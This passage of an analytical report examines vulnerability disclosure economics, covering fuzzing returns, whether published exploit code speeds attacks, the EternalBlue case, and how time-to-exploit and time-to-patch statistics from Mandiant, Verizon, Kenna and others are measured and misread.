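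Even when a developer fixes a serious bug, organizations that run the software may not learn that they need the new version. Many of them decide what to install by checking for CVE numbers, and Ding and Le Goues found CVE records for only 98 of the 23,907 bugs, including 40 of the 438 that let an input write to memory it shouldn't. These counts are minimums, because a CVE record doesn't always link to the OSS-Fuzz report. Google has since reduced the problem by automatically publishing OSS-Fuzz's security bugs in OSV, a public vulnerability database, but this helps only organizations whose tools check it.

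AI may shorten the wait for a repair. Zhang and colleagues gave an AI agent 588 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found, and its patches stopped the crash in 52.4% of cases. The share of correct repairs was probably lower, because a patch can stop a crash without removing the underlying flaw. Developers would still have to review and release the patches, and users would still have to install them.

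**Neglected and closed software.** OSS-Fuzz covers only a small part of all software. A project must be important enough to qualify, and someone has to write its harnesses and respond to bug reports, which rules out abandoned projects. Görz and colleagues began their study because it was unclear whether developers update harnesses as the code changes.

Some commercial companies fuzz their own products thoroughly. Microsoft's fuzzer SAGE found a third of all the bugs discovered in Windows 7, even though it ran after the other checks, according to a study cited by Keller and colleagues. A company that doesn't do this leaves the fuzzing to outsiders, and attackers can fuzz its products without the source code. AFL probably helps attackers more than defenders with such products, but there is no count of how many there are.

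### Does more fuzzing favor defense?

The case for defenders is stronger if fuzzing becomes less productive as people do more of it, because an attacker who arrives late then finds little. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) tested this on almost 300 open-source programs, using AFL and a similar fuzzer, LibFuzzer. To calculate what extra machines would have found, Böhme and Falk sped up the recorded runs, assuming that the machines shared discoveries instantly.

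Finding the same bugs twice as fast took only twice as many machines. But each additional bug in the same amount of time took exponentially more. A simple model explains both results. If a random input triggers bug $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of different bugs after $n$ inputs is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the easiest bug, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs then finds only about one more bug, so finding the tenth takes about 500 times as many inputs as finding the first. The real bugs in the experiments seemed to follow a similar pattern, with a few very common bugs and many rare ones.

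Böhme and Falk illustrate the consequence with a hypothetical example. Google fuzzes with 25,000 machines until it stops finding bugs, then uses 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five more critical bugs. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would then find at most about five more.

They also estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, would have at most a 15% chance of finding even one. That looks too low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling, which would give the attacker a roughly 50% chance. Still, few attackers could afford 5 million machines.

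The same pattern means that whoever first fuzzes a piece of software can, with little effort, find most of the bugs that a fuzzer can find at all. Google fuzzed FreeType early, so finding more bugs in it this way now takes exponentially more effort. Neglected libraries and closed products don't have this protection.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, reach a related conclusion about rising investment on both sides. In their model, a system has $N$ vulnerabilities, and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender missed. If the attacker finds $A$ and the defender finds $D$, neither more than $N$, the expected number of zero-days is

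$$A \cdot \frac{N - D}{N}$$

With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Vulnerabilities each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders put in little effort, they mostly find different bugs, so more effort by both helps attackers. Once defenders have found more than half of the bugs, more effort by both helps defenders. A better fuzzer that both sides can use has the same effect as more effort, so it could help attackers at first and defenders later.

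The model makes simplifying assumptions, and the fuzzing studies bear on each of them:

- Effort brings proportional results. Böhme and Falk found that it doesn't, so reaching the last few bugs costs far more than the model implies. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern, and the attacker faces the same rising cost.
- The two sides' finds are unrelated. With fuzzers, both sides tend to find the common bugs first, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favors the defender.
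- Nobody adds new vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz's steady three or four reports a week per project show that developers do. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defense wins in the long run only if defenders find most vulnerabilities and do so faster than new ones appear.

The overlap also answers an older objection, which Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute to Eric Rescorla, that hunting for flaws achieves little because attackers are unlikely ever to find the same ones as defenders. If a fuzzer finds a bug easily, an attacker with the same fuzzer can too, so fixing that bug removes a flaw the attacker could have used. Rescorla's argument may still hold for flaws that take a skilled person months to find.

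For common memory errors in OSS-Fuzz projects, the evidence fits the later, defensive stage of the model. The backlog shrinks, and the service catches most of the new bugs it finds within a week. But in the model, a vulnerability is harmless once the defender has found it. That holds for a bug that a developer fixes before release, but one already installed on many machines can still do harm.

A new kind of tool can also restart the contest. AISLE argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that fuzzing never "finished" OpenSSL, since each improvement in tools exposes bugs that earlier ones missed. AISLE sells AI systems that find bugs, so it has an interest in the claim, but Böhme and Falk's results are compatible with it. The exponential growth they found in required computing power applies to running more of the same fuzzer. A smarter fuzzer, or an AI model such as Claude Mythos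 Preview, can make rare bugs easy to find, and then getting the new tool first matters more than having fuzzed first.

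## Exploit code published before and after the patch

A flaw found after software is released needs a patch, and somebody may publish exploit code before the maker releases that patch or before users install it. Most researchers who find a flaw practice coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maker privately and withhold the details until a patch is ready. Others publish the details without waiting for a patch, either to force the maker to act or because it dismissed their report, as Microsoft dismissed Delpy's.

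Researchers have far more data to test this part of the dispute over publishing than they have for the rest, because patches and exploit code both have publication dates.

### Attacks on 473 vulnerabilities

The largest tests come from Kenna Security, whose software helps organizations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyzed its data. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020) finds evidence that 473 of the more than 18,000 CVEs of 2019 were exploited in the wild. The largest of the six sources of this evidence is Fortinet, whose firewalls recognize attack traffic and record an attempt even if the organization behind the firewall doesn't run the vulnerable software.

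These vulnerabilities followed no usual order of events. The first event was the patch for 40% of them, the CVE entry for another 40%, exploit code for 12.5% and exploitation for 7%. When exploit code existed, it came out before the patch only about a quarter of the time. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found a lower share, 14%, among 11,079 public exploits for vulnerabilities in general.

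Cyentia then plotted one curve for repairs and another for attacks. Organizations had fixed half of their vulnerable machines a month after the patch and 80% after five months. Of the organizations that would ever detect an attack on a given flaw, half had done so after about two and a half months and 80% after six. When exploit code came out before the patch, the attack curve ran 47 days earlier on average. Cyentia judged that attackers were ahead for 12 of the 15 months it studied in those cases, compared with nine months for all flaws.

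"Ahead" is a loose term because the curves measure different things. Neither curve shows how many of the attacked organizations still had an unpatched machine. For three-quarters of the flaws, attacks reached fewer than one in 11,000 organizations, so half of the attacked organizations could be two or three companies.

### Three explanations for a 98-day shift

A year later, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) repeated the comparison with almost 60,000 CVEs from 2017 to 2020 and scans of 13 million machines at nearly 500 organizations. The shift grew from 47 days to 98. The report warns against reading much into the exact number, because the two attack curves drift apart over time, so a longer study will always produce a larger average.

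It then tests three explanations for the shift:

1. Early code leads organizations to repair sooner, which would help defenders.
2. Early code lets security companies write detection signatures sooner, so they notice attacks that were already happening. This would also help defenders.
3. Early code lets attackers start sooner.

To test the explanation about repairs, Cyentia compared how long organizations took after a flaw's CVE entry appeared:

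| | Exploit code before patch | Patch before exploit code |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to repair | 63 days | 53 days |
| Half-life | 112 days | 97 days |

Kenna Security rejected this explanation because repairs were somewhat slower when the code came first. The mean repair times are oddly low, since a few very slow repairs should pull a mean above the half-life. They are approximations because many machines remained unpatched when the study ended, and they may leave out the slowest repairs. The half-lives are safer to rely on, and they also show slower repairs when the code came first.

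Kenna Security tested the role of signatures in two ways. If signatures merely revealed attacks already under way, detections should jump on the day a signature comes out. The first recorded attack fell on that day for 17% of the flaws, but the day accounted for less than 0.2% of all recorded exploitation, which Kenna Security took as a sign that signatures explain little. This is weak evidence, since attacks spread evenly over two years would put only 0.14% on any one day. The second test is more convincing. Signatures tended to appear sooner when the patch came before the exploit code, probably because the maker and the security companies had coordinated, so early exploit code didn't seem to speed up detection.

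That left the explanation that favors attackers, which the report supports with figures on volume. Exploited flaws with public exploit code drew nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as those without, and six times as many organizations detected attacks on them. Among flaws that let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine, those with public exploit code drew almost 30 times as much activity.

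In the same report, exploit code existed for 6.5% of all the CVEs, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited one in five flaws with public code, compared with about one in 39 of the others.

### What Kenna Security didn't rule out

Kenna Security tested two alternatives and kept the remaining explanation, but wrote that it had "ruled out all other hypotheses that might explain this shift". The previous year's report had said that a proper test would also need to account for other differences between the two groups of flaws. The new report did little to account for them, and there are at least four to consider.

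The 98 days are counted from the patch's release, so a late patch makes attacks look faster. Suppose two makers learn of similar flaws on the same day. Exploit code for both comes out on day 10 and attacks on both begin on day 40, but one maker releases its patch on day 0 and the other on day 30. Counted from the patch, attacks begin after 40 days on the first flaw and after 10 on the second. The second flaw, whose code came out before its patch, appears to have been attacked 30 days sooner, though attacks on both began on the same day. Slow makers are bound to be overrepresented in the group where code came first, so this effect must account for some of the 98 days, but probably not most, because in the 2019 data 94% of patches were out within a month of the CVE entry.

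The same effect could account for the slower repairs. Repair time is measured from when the CVE entry appears, so it includes any wait for a patch. Once a patch was available, organizations may have installed it just as fast in both groups.

Early attacks can lead to early exploit code, because researchers who discover attackers using an unpatched flaw may analyze the attack and publish a demonstration. In the 2019 data, 21% of first recorded attacks came before any public exploit code, so this must happen at least sometimes.

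Flaws that are easy to exploit and give an attacker a lot attract both researchers, who write demonstrations, and criminals, who attack them. The demonstrations need not cause the attacks, or the attacks the demonstrations. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found that some categories of vulnerability are much more likely than others to get public exploit code. *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams) found that attackers who go after large numbers of victims are selective about which flaws they build attacks for and prefer easy ones. Kenna Security reported in 2020 that exploit code often appears around the day of the patch. It thought the most likely reason was that everybody had realized the flaw was important.

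Kenna Security acknowledges that penetration testers cause some of the detections. Testers mostly use public exploits, for example through Metasploit, so publishing exploit code raises the attack count even if no criminal uses it.

Attractiveness and testing both weaken the fifteenfold figure. The figure also compares flaws that have public code with flaws that don't, whether or not a patch was available when the code came out, so it doesn't measure the harm of publishing before the patch. If it did measure cause and effect, it would be an argument against ever publishing exploit code, a conclusion Kenna Security hints at. Kenna's report also describes the figure both as a total and as an average per flaw. The difference matters because nearly twice as many exploited flaws had no public code as had it.

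Errors in the dates could also create a false link between code and exploitation. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement were actually the dates when exploit code was published, which one program had put in the wrong category. After the correction, the number of vulnerabilities apparently attacked before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Nobody has reported such a mistake in Kenna Security's data, but that data also combines several sources, and the company's report gives averages and charts without the underlying records.

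Kenna Security, which commissioned the report, sells a product that ranks flaws for repair, so it has an interest in the report's advice to watch for new exploit code and fix those flaws first. The advice is sound even if public code only predicts attacks. Whether researchers should withhold their code depends on whether publishing it causes attacks, which this study can't determine.

### What happens to attacks after disclosure

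Older studies looked at disclosure in general, which may mean a description of the flaw, exploit code or both. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, counted attacks on 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week, from November 2002 to December 2003. They picked 328 vulnerabilities at random and sorted them, for each period, into those still secret, those public without a patch, and those with a patch. They could tell which flaws had been secret because those flaws had become public by the time of the study.

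Their simplest estimate is that publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, but the calculation contains a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between two of the periods, and the calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign lowers the estimate to about 0.25. It also lowers the matching estimate, that a patch for a known flaw prevents 0.48 attacks a day, to roughly zero.

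The regressions are a better guide because they control for other differences between flaws and periods. In the most detailed one, attacks jump when a flaw becomes public without a patch, then gradually decline. Results for patches vary by method. In one regression, flaws with patches drew slightly more attacks than published flaws without them, but in the one that also tracks the passage of time, a patch for a known flaw cut attacks sharply. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few cases can strongly affect the results.

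Arora and his co-authors found that when software makers published a flaw and a patch together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. They concluded that attackers learn from patches, since a patch shows which part of the program was wrong. This complicates the idea that a patch should always come first. Holding back exploit code slows attackers down, but they can still learn from the patch.

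Early disclosure also had a benefit that Kenna Security's comparison can't detect. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) found that makers respond quickly when someone discloses a flaw without warning, although attacks also increase. If publishing exploit code pushes makers to write patches, the code should come out before the patch. Kenna Security's 2020 report instead argues that because code so often comes out first, exploits can't be driving the development of patches. Measuring the benefit would require knowing how long makers would have taken without the disclosure.

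Disclosing a flaw publicly can greatly increase attacks on it. Bilge and Dumitraş studied 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, and the volume of attacks afterward rose by a factor of up to 100,000, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy. Because this compares each flaw with itself, differences in how attractive the flaws were to attackers can't explain the rise. The rise is better evidence about the effect of publicity in general than about the effect of exploit code, since disclosure usually brings a description and a patch at about the same time. The 100,000-fold figure is also the most extreme case, and attacks can multiply by a huge factor when there were only a handful of targeted ones to begin with.

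Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, came closest to comparing disclosure methods, by looking at vulnerabilities that researchers had disclosed in full and others with limited disclosure. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks was the same. The effect was larger when many other vulnerabilities were coming out, which suggests that attackers take advantage of overworked defenders.

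The same number of attacks can cause more break-ins if they come earlier, when fewer machines are patched. In Kenna Security's 2019 data, half of the vulnerable machines were unpatched after one month and a fifth after five months. If full disclosure moved 100 attacks on such machines from the fifth month to the first, about 50 would succeed instead of 20. If publishing details mostly changes when attacks happen, as Mitra and Ransbotham's result suggests, then much of the fifteenfold difference in attack volume must come from the kinds of flaws that attract public code.

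A more recent study, *The CVE Wayback Machine* (Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, 2023), found that attackers often don't wait for public code. The researchers rented about 300 cloud servers at a time and replaced each one after ten minutes, which let them collect traffic at five million addresses over two years. They later ran this traffic through Cisco's detection rules for Snort, including traffic that had arrived before the rules existed. This avoids the problem Kenna Security had with signatures, because a new rule could also reveal old attacks.

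The study found attacks on 63 new vulnerabilities, and public exploit code came before the first attack for only 39% of them. The code came first far more often in Kenna Security's 2019 data. Replaying old traffic probably explains some of the difference, though the sample is small and includes only flaws that attackers could reach over the internet.

Detection rules were ready before the public exploit code for 74% of the flaws, but before the first attack for only 56%. Late rules were often only a few days late. Cisco had a rule ready before the flaw became public in just eight cases, and in five of those someone affiliated with Cisco had found the flaw. Pauley and his co-authors estimated that rules would have been ready before the first attack 65% of the time if makers had warned Cisco in advance. Advance warning therefore seems to help detection more than public code does, which fits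 Kenna Security's finding that signatures appear sooner when the patch comes first.

A patch or a detection rule protects a machine only after someone installs it. Householder and colleagues found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities, and half of these exploits appeared within two days. The average was 91 days because some came out much later. Few organizations patch in two days. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of how quickly people update ten common desktop programs, found that typically no more than 14% of vulnerable machines had the patch by the time an exploit came out. So even when the patch comes out before the exploit, most vulnerable machines usually don't have it yet.

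### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. It takes over a machine through the network, and the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The US National Security Agency developed it for its own use, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it. In public, events followed the order that coordinated disclosure aims for:

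| Date (2017) | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry worm spreads around the world | 59 |

WannaCry locked the files on each computer, demanded a ransom, and used EternalBlue to reach the next one. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. The time to exploit was 59 days if WannaCry counts as the first attack, but it was negative if the NSA used its exploit before March, as seems likely. In that case, Microsoft's patch came years too late to protect the agency's targets.

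The dates suggest that public code made a difference. No worm appeared in the 31 days when criminals could study the patch but had no working exploit, and one appeared 28 days after they got the exploit. BlueKeep followed a similar course two years later, when researchers' honeypots began to crash only after Metasploit had released its module. Two cases can't show what attackers would have done without the code, but both flaws were attractive targets from the day of the patch, so attractiveness alone doesn't explain the timing.

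Windows users had almost two months to install the patch before the outbreak, and many didn't. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. If organizations had patched at the average speed in Kenna Security's 2019 data, between a fifth and a half of their machines would still have been unpatched 59 days after its release. Windows XP owners had no free patch to install, because Microsoft had stopped supporting XP and released one only after the outbreak began.

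It still mattered that the patch came before the exploit. If the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue on 14 February and the worm had again followed 28 days later, it would have struck on 14 March, the day the patch came out, when every machine was vulnerable. By the same rough estimate, it would have found two to five times as many targets.

On 27 June, 105 days after the patch, a more destructive program called NotPetya also used EternalBlue. It combined the exploit with password-stealing code based on Mimikatz, so it could also spread to patched computers on the same network.

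## Time to exploit and time to patch, 2018 to 2026

Windows users had 59 days to install the EternalBlue patch before WannaCry. Two sets of yearly figures suggest that defenders now rarely get that long. Mandiant publishes the mean time to exploit for vulnerabilities it tracks, and Verizon publishes the median time organizations take to fix flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities.

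| Period | Mandiant: mean time to exploit | Verizon: median time to patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days | – |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days | – |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days | – |
| 2023 | 5 days | – |
| 2024 | −1 day | 32 days |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | 43 days |

The Mandiant figures up to early 2021 come from SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, the next two from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the negative ones from Help Net Security's article on *M-Trends 2026*. CyberScoop quotes both Verizon medians. Verizon's reporting years run from November to October, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), so its latest figure covers the year ending in October 2025.

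Mandiant counts its 7 days from the patch's release, while Verizon seems to count its 43 days from the day an organization's scanner detects the flaw. The two figures therefore can't be added to give attackers a 50-day head start.

Verizon's 43-day median is also not a half-life, because organizations fully fixed only 26% of the catalog's flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median presumably covers only the flaws they finished fixing, which makes patching look faster than it was. The 26% figure makes patching look less complete than it was, since an organization that has patched 99 of 100 machines hasn't fully fixed the flaw.

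Security Point Break (2026) reports that organizations fixed 63.7 million instances of vulnerabilities in 2025, about 30% more than the year before. But the number of instances rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. The longer median is what one would expect when teams' workload grows faster than their output.

### How Mandiant counts

Mandiant's time-to-exploit analyses have included zero-days from the start. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), in *Think Fast*, examined 60 vulnerabilities from January 2018 to September 2019 and found that attackers had exploited 58% of them before a patch was available. In 2023, the share was 70% (97 of 138). matthewnichols (2024), in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, notes that Mandiant's zero-day count excludes vulnerabilities in products that no longer get patches.

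Summaries of Mandiant's work differ on whether time to exploit is measured from the patch or from disclosure. The difference matters less than it might because 59% of the 60 early flaws were disclosed and patched on the same day. The average gap between disclosure and patch was about nine days.

The 2018–2019 sample included any flaw that was exploited or received its CVE number in that period, while the samples for 2021–2022 and 2023 contain only flaws disclosed in those years. One flaw in the 2018–2019 sample dated from 2010, though Mandiant first saw attackers use it in 2019. In a sample of 60, a wait of eight or nine years adds about 50 days to the mean. If the published mean of 63 days comes from this sample, that one flaw could account for most of it, unless Mandiant removed such extremes before averaging.

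Attackers do not appear to have become faster at exploiting flaws in the first month after a patch, though this is a rough comparison of small groups, about 25 flaws in the early sample and 41 in 2023. In the early sample, Metrick and colleagues report that 12% of all flaws were first exploited within a week of the patch and another 15% within a month. Among only the flaws first exploited after a patch, the shares are about 29% within a week and 64% within a month. For 2023, CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* gives 29% and 56%.

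In 2023, only two of the 41 patched flaws went more than six months before an attack, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years. The sampling rule explains some of this drop, because Mandiant published the 2023 analysis in October 2024 and couldn't include attacks that came much later. According to CPO Magazine, Mandiant also has evidence that attackers are deliberately working faster to beat patching schedules.

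The fall in time to exploit from 63 days to 5 seems to come mostly from a larger share of zero-days and fewer very late attacks, though part of it comes from a change in how the data were counted.

### What a negative mean does and does not say

If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean time to exploit is −7 days, although defenders had a patch first in nine of the ten cases. The mean is also −7 days if attackers exploit all ten flaws a week before the patch.

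In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, takes the figure to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That is probably true, but the share of exploited vulnerabilities that were zero-days is better evidence for it, and that share was already above half in 2018.

The drop from −1 to −7 also doesn't require a surge in zero-days. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google, which owns Mandiant, counted 100 zero-days exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and the count has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years. A few long espionage campaigns could move the mean by themselves. Kutscher describes spies who remained for nearly 400 days on network devices that can't run security software. If such a group got in through an unknown flaw and nobody noticed for 400 days, that one flaw would lower the mean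 of a 100-flaw sample by four days.

A mean over exploited flaws also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the ratio of newly recognized exploited vulnerabilities to new CVEs was 1.4% in the first half of 2026. An administrator who treats "minus seven days" as the deadline for every patch will waste a lot of effort.

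Time to exploit measures only how soon the first attack comes. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw exploited most often in 2025 were all zero-days, but patching could still prevent many later attacks. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups exploited the flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more did so afterward. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups likewise began exploiting the SAP flaw after its April patch. An organization that only the later groups would have attacked could protect itself completely against that flaw by patching quickly.

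### How good the dates are

First-exploitation dates are often secret, and some are known only to the month or quarter. In those cases Mandiant assumes the latest plausible date, so the true times to exploit are probably shorter than the published ones. Better reporting therefore shortens the measured time even if attackers do nothing differently.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy show that the public record of exploitation dates is weak. Of the 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities they collected, 3,756 had a usable exploitation date, but 2,401 of those dates were the day a catalog listed the flaw. Only 875 came from a direct observation, nearly always by a honeypot. Catalogs also list flaws in bulk. CISA listed 287 on 3 November 2021, the day its catalog opened, and another catalog's backlog of 2,523 entries entered the researchers' database on a single day in June 2026. In all, 1,041 exploitation dates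 fell on such days and don't show when attacks began.

They had a patch date for only 590 of the flaws, and 532 of those dates came from Red Hat or Microsoft. They could tell whether the exploitation or the patch came first for 366 of the 590:

- 135 of the 590 had an exploitation date from a bulk listing.
- Another 89 had both dates on the same day, with no way to order them.
- For 307, the patch came first, by a median of 188 days.
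- For 59, the exploitation came first, by a median of 7.6 days.

Exploitation came first in 16% of the cases where Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could establish the order of events, against 70% in Mandiant's sample for 2023. Mandiant's dates are probably better because it investigates break-ins, while a catalog may list a flaw months or years after the first attack. But Mandiant's sample leans toward the serious intrusions that companies pay it to investigate. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy decline to give a single mean because it would mix zero-days with flaws attacked long after the patch.

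Other companies' figures differ even more, mostly because they measure different things. Rapid7 (2026) reports that the median time from a severe flaw's publication to its entry in CISA's catalog fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, while the number of severe new flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146. The median could have fallen because attackers exploited flaws sooner, because CISA listed them sooner, or both. According to TechTarget, Rapid7's report for 2022 gave a median of one day, but that was the time to exploitation in a selection of notable flaws, so the two medians don't show that attackers slowed down.

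| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | Mean, patch to first exploitation | −7 days |
| Rapid7, 2025 | Median, publication to CISA's catalog, severe flaws | 5 days |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | Median, publication to first evidence of exploitation | 80 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, November 2026 | Median, disclosure to evidence of exploitation, where the evidence came later | 298 days |

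VulnCheck's median was 120 days in 2025, so it too is falling. But about 30% of the 495 flaws behind the 80-day figure had been public for more than a year, and the median drops when researchers document fewer old cases. Other numbers from the company look flat. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that of the 884 flaws first seen exploited in 2025, 29% were exploited by the day they were published, up from 23.6% in 2024, but the share fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. About 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025.

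The Zero Day Clock, a website that security experts widely endorsed in 2026, shows the sharpest fall in time to exploit, from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days. Jericho (2026, *Zero Day Clock*) objects that almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018, and that CVE records don't include the date a flaw became public. A wrong disclosure date can make an ordinary flaw look like a zero-day. The site counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, the commercial database Jericho works on, counted 89. Jericho has a stake in that comparison, but Google counted only 78. He concedes that he can't prove the trend is an artifact without the site's raw data.

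The Zero Day Clock's method is also bound to make recent years look fast. It groups flaws by year and takes the median time to exploit for each, but the slower attacks on recent flaws haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws from every year, after 0, 10, 100, 700 and 1,500 days. All five attacks on the 2018 flaws have happened by now, and the median is 100 days. For flaws published four months ago, only the first three have happened, and the median is 10 days. The time to exploit seems to have fallen by 90%, though attackers are no faster.

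### From days to exposed machines

A defender cares about how many machines are still open when the attack arrives. If organizations fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every $h$ days, the share still open $t$ days after the patch is

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

With a half-life of 30 days, Mandiant's means translate into the following shares:

| Mean time to exploit | Machines still unpatched |
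|---|---|
| 63 days | 23% |
| 44 days | 36% |
| 32 days | 48% |
| 5 days | 89% |
| −1 or −7 days | 100% |

Most of the loss came when the time to exploit fell from 32 days to 5. The further fall to −7 days added only 11 points to the loss because little was left to lose by then.

Slower patching matters less than faster attacks in this calculation. Lengthening the half-life from 32 days to 43 raises the open share from 26% to 36% at day 63, but only from 90% to 92% at day 5. To have 23% of machines open on day 5, defenders would need a half-life of 2.4 days. According to VulnCheck, CISA's latest directive to US federal agencies recommends a similar pace, with patching in as little as three days when there is evidence of exploitation and the flaw is severe, exposed or easy to attack automatically.

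The table treats every attack as if it came on the average day, which exaggerates the change. If attackers hit half of all flaws on the day of the patch and the other half on day 126, the mean is 63 days, and the formula gives 23% of machines open to attack. But all the machines are open in the first half of cases and about 5% in the second, so the true average is 53%.

Mandiant's breakdowns make a better estimate possible. Here each group of flaws gets a typical day of first attack, and the open share for that day comes from the same 30-day half-life:

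| First exploitation | Flaws, 2018–2019 | Flaws, 2023 | Machines still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 58% | 70% | 100% |
| Within a week (day 3) | 12% | 9% | 93% |
| Within a month (day 18) | 15% | 8% | 66% |
| Later (day 120) | 15% | 13% | 6% |

The average open share at the first attack comes to about 80% in 2018–2019 and 84% in 2023. The assumed days are guesses, but no reasonable choice of days would produce a rise from 23% to 89%, because zero-days alone put the early figure at 58% or more. Defenders were already badly exposed to the first attack in 2018, but Mandiant's mean did not show it.

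### Real repair curves

Organizations patch the easy machines quickly and leave the difficult ones for a long time. In Kenna Security's 2021 data, organizations had fixed a quarter of their vulnerable Microsoft products after 9 days, half after 28 and three-quarters after 180. The formula assumes that they fix half of what is left every 28 days, so it predicts three-quarters by day 56. It therefore underestimates patching in the first week and greatly overestimates it in the third month, when more than a quarter of the machines were still open.

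Many half-lives are also far longer than 30 days. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* reports a half-life of 159 days across more than 500 organizations and all kinds of flaws, including minor ones that organizations don't rush to fix. At that rate, 76% of machines would still be vulnerable on day 63.

The same data give a mean repair time of 183 days. A constant half-life of 159 days would give a mean of 229 days, so the reported mean, like Kenna Security's, probably leaves out the slowest repairs. Empirical Security adds that a team can improve its mean by closing easy cases and leaving hard ones open.

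Which company made the software has a huge effect on repair speed. These are the days organizations took to fix each share of their vulnerable products:

| Maker | 25% fixed | 50% fixed | 75% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | – | 15 | 153 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 28 | 180 |
| Apache | 48 | 129 | 237 |
| Adobe | 19 | 179 | 648 |
| Cisco | 167 | 355 | 919 |
| Linux | 426 | 820 | 1,394 |
| SAP | 916 | 991 | 1,286 |

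Organizations eliminated half of their Google and Microsoft flaws in about 22 days on average, compared with about 900 days for Linux and SAP. The same organizations patched both groups, so carelessness can't fully explain the difference. Kenna Security credits Google and Microsoft's frequent automatic updates. Patching an accounting system or industrial controller can require a temporary shutdown, which someone has to approve. The number of SAP flaws didn't fall quickly at first, as it usually does for other products. Almost none disappeared for two and a half years, and then half did within a year, which looks more like companies replacing old versions than patching them.

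Attack speeds varied much less between vendors than patching speeds did. Patches stayed ahead of attacks for all of the two years studied in Google and Microsoft products, but for only three months in Siemens and WordPress products. A mean time to exploit of five days is therefore a serious problem for an organization that runs Microsoft software, but it makes almost no difference to one that runs SAP, whose software would have been almost entirely unpatched even after 63 days.

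These data end in 2020, and more recent figures don't suggest that patching has caught up. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* draws on more than a billion repair records for flaws in CISA's catalog, from 10,000 organizations over four years. The share of flaws still open after 7 days and after 30 days grew. For 88% of 52 prominent flaws, organizations took longer to repair the flaw than attackers took to exploit it. Qualys sells patching tools. It also picked flaws that had become famous for being exploited, so the 88% can't be generalized to ordinary flaws. The 7-day and 30-day findings rest on much more data.

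### Did tools cause the change?

Some of the tools in the earlier cases are too old to explain the change in time to exploit by themselves. Metasploit dates from 2003, and ZMap and AFL from 2013, while Mandiant's series begins in 2018. Metasploit modules and published exploit code work mostly on known flaws, so they explain little of the growing share of zero-days. Fuzzers find unknown flaws and could explain more of it, but attackers' fuzzing leaves no record.

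Published exploit code sometimes has a clear effect on attacks against individual flaws. Metrick and colleagues list nine vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019, in products such as Drupal and Cisco's firewalls, that attackers exploited within two days of the code's release. But for 2023, Mandiant found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks. Of that year's flaws with public exploit code, 72% had no known exploitation.

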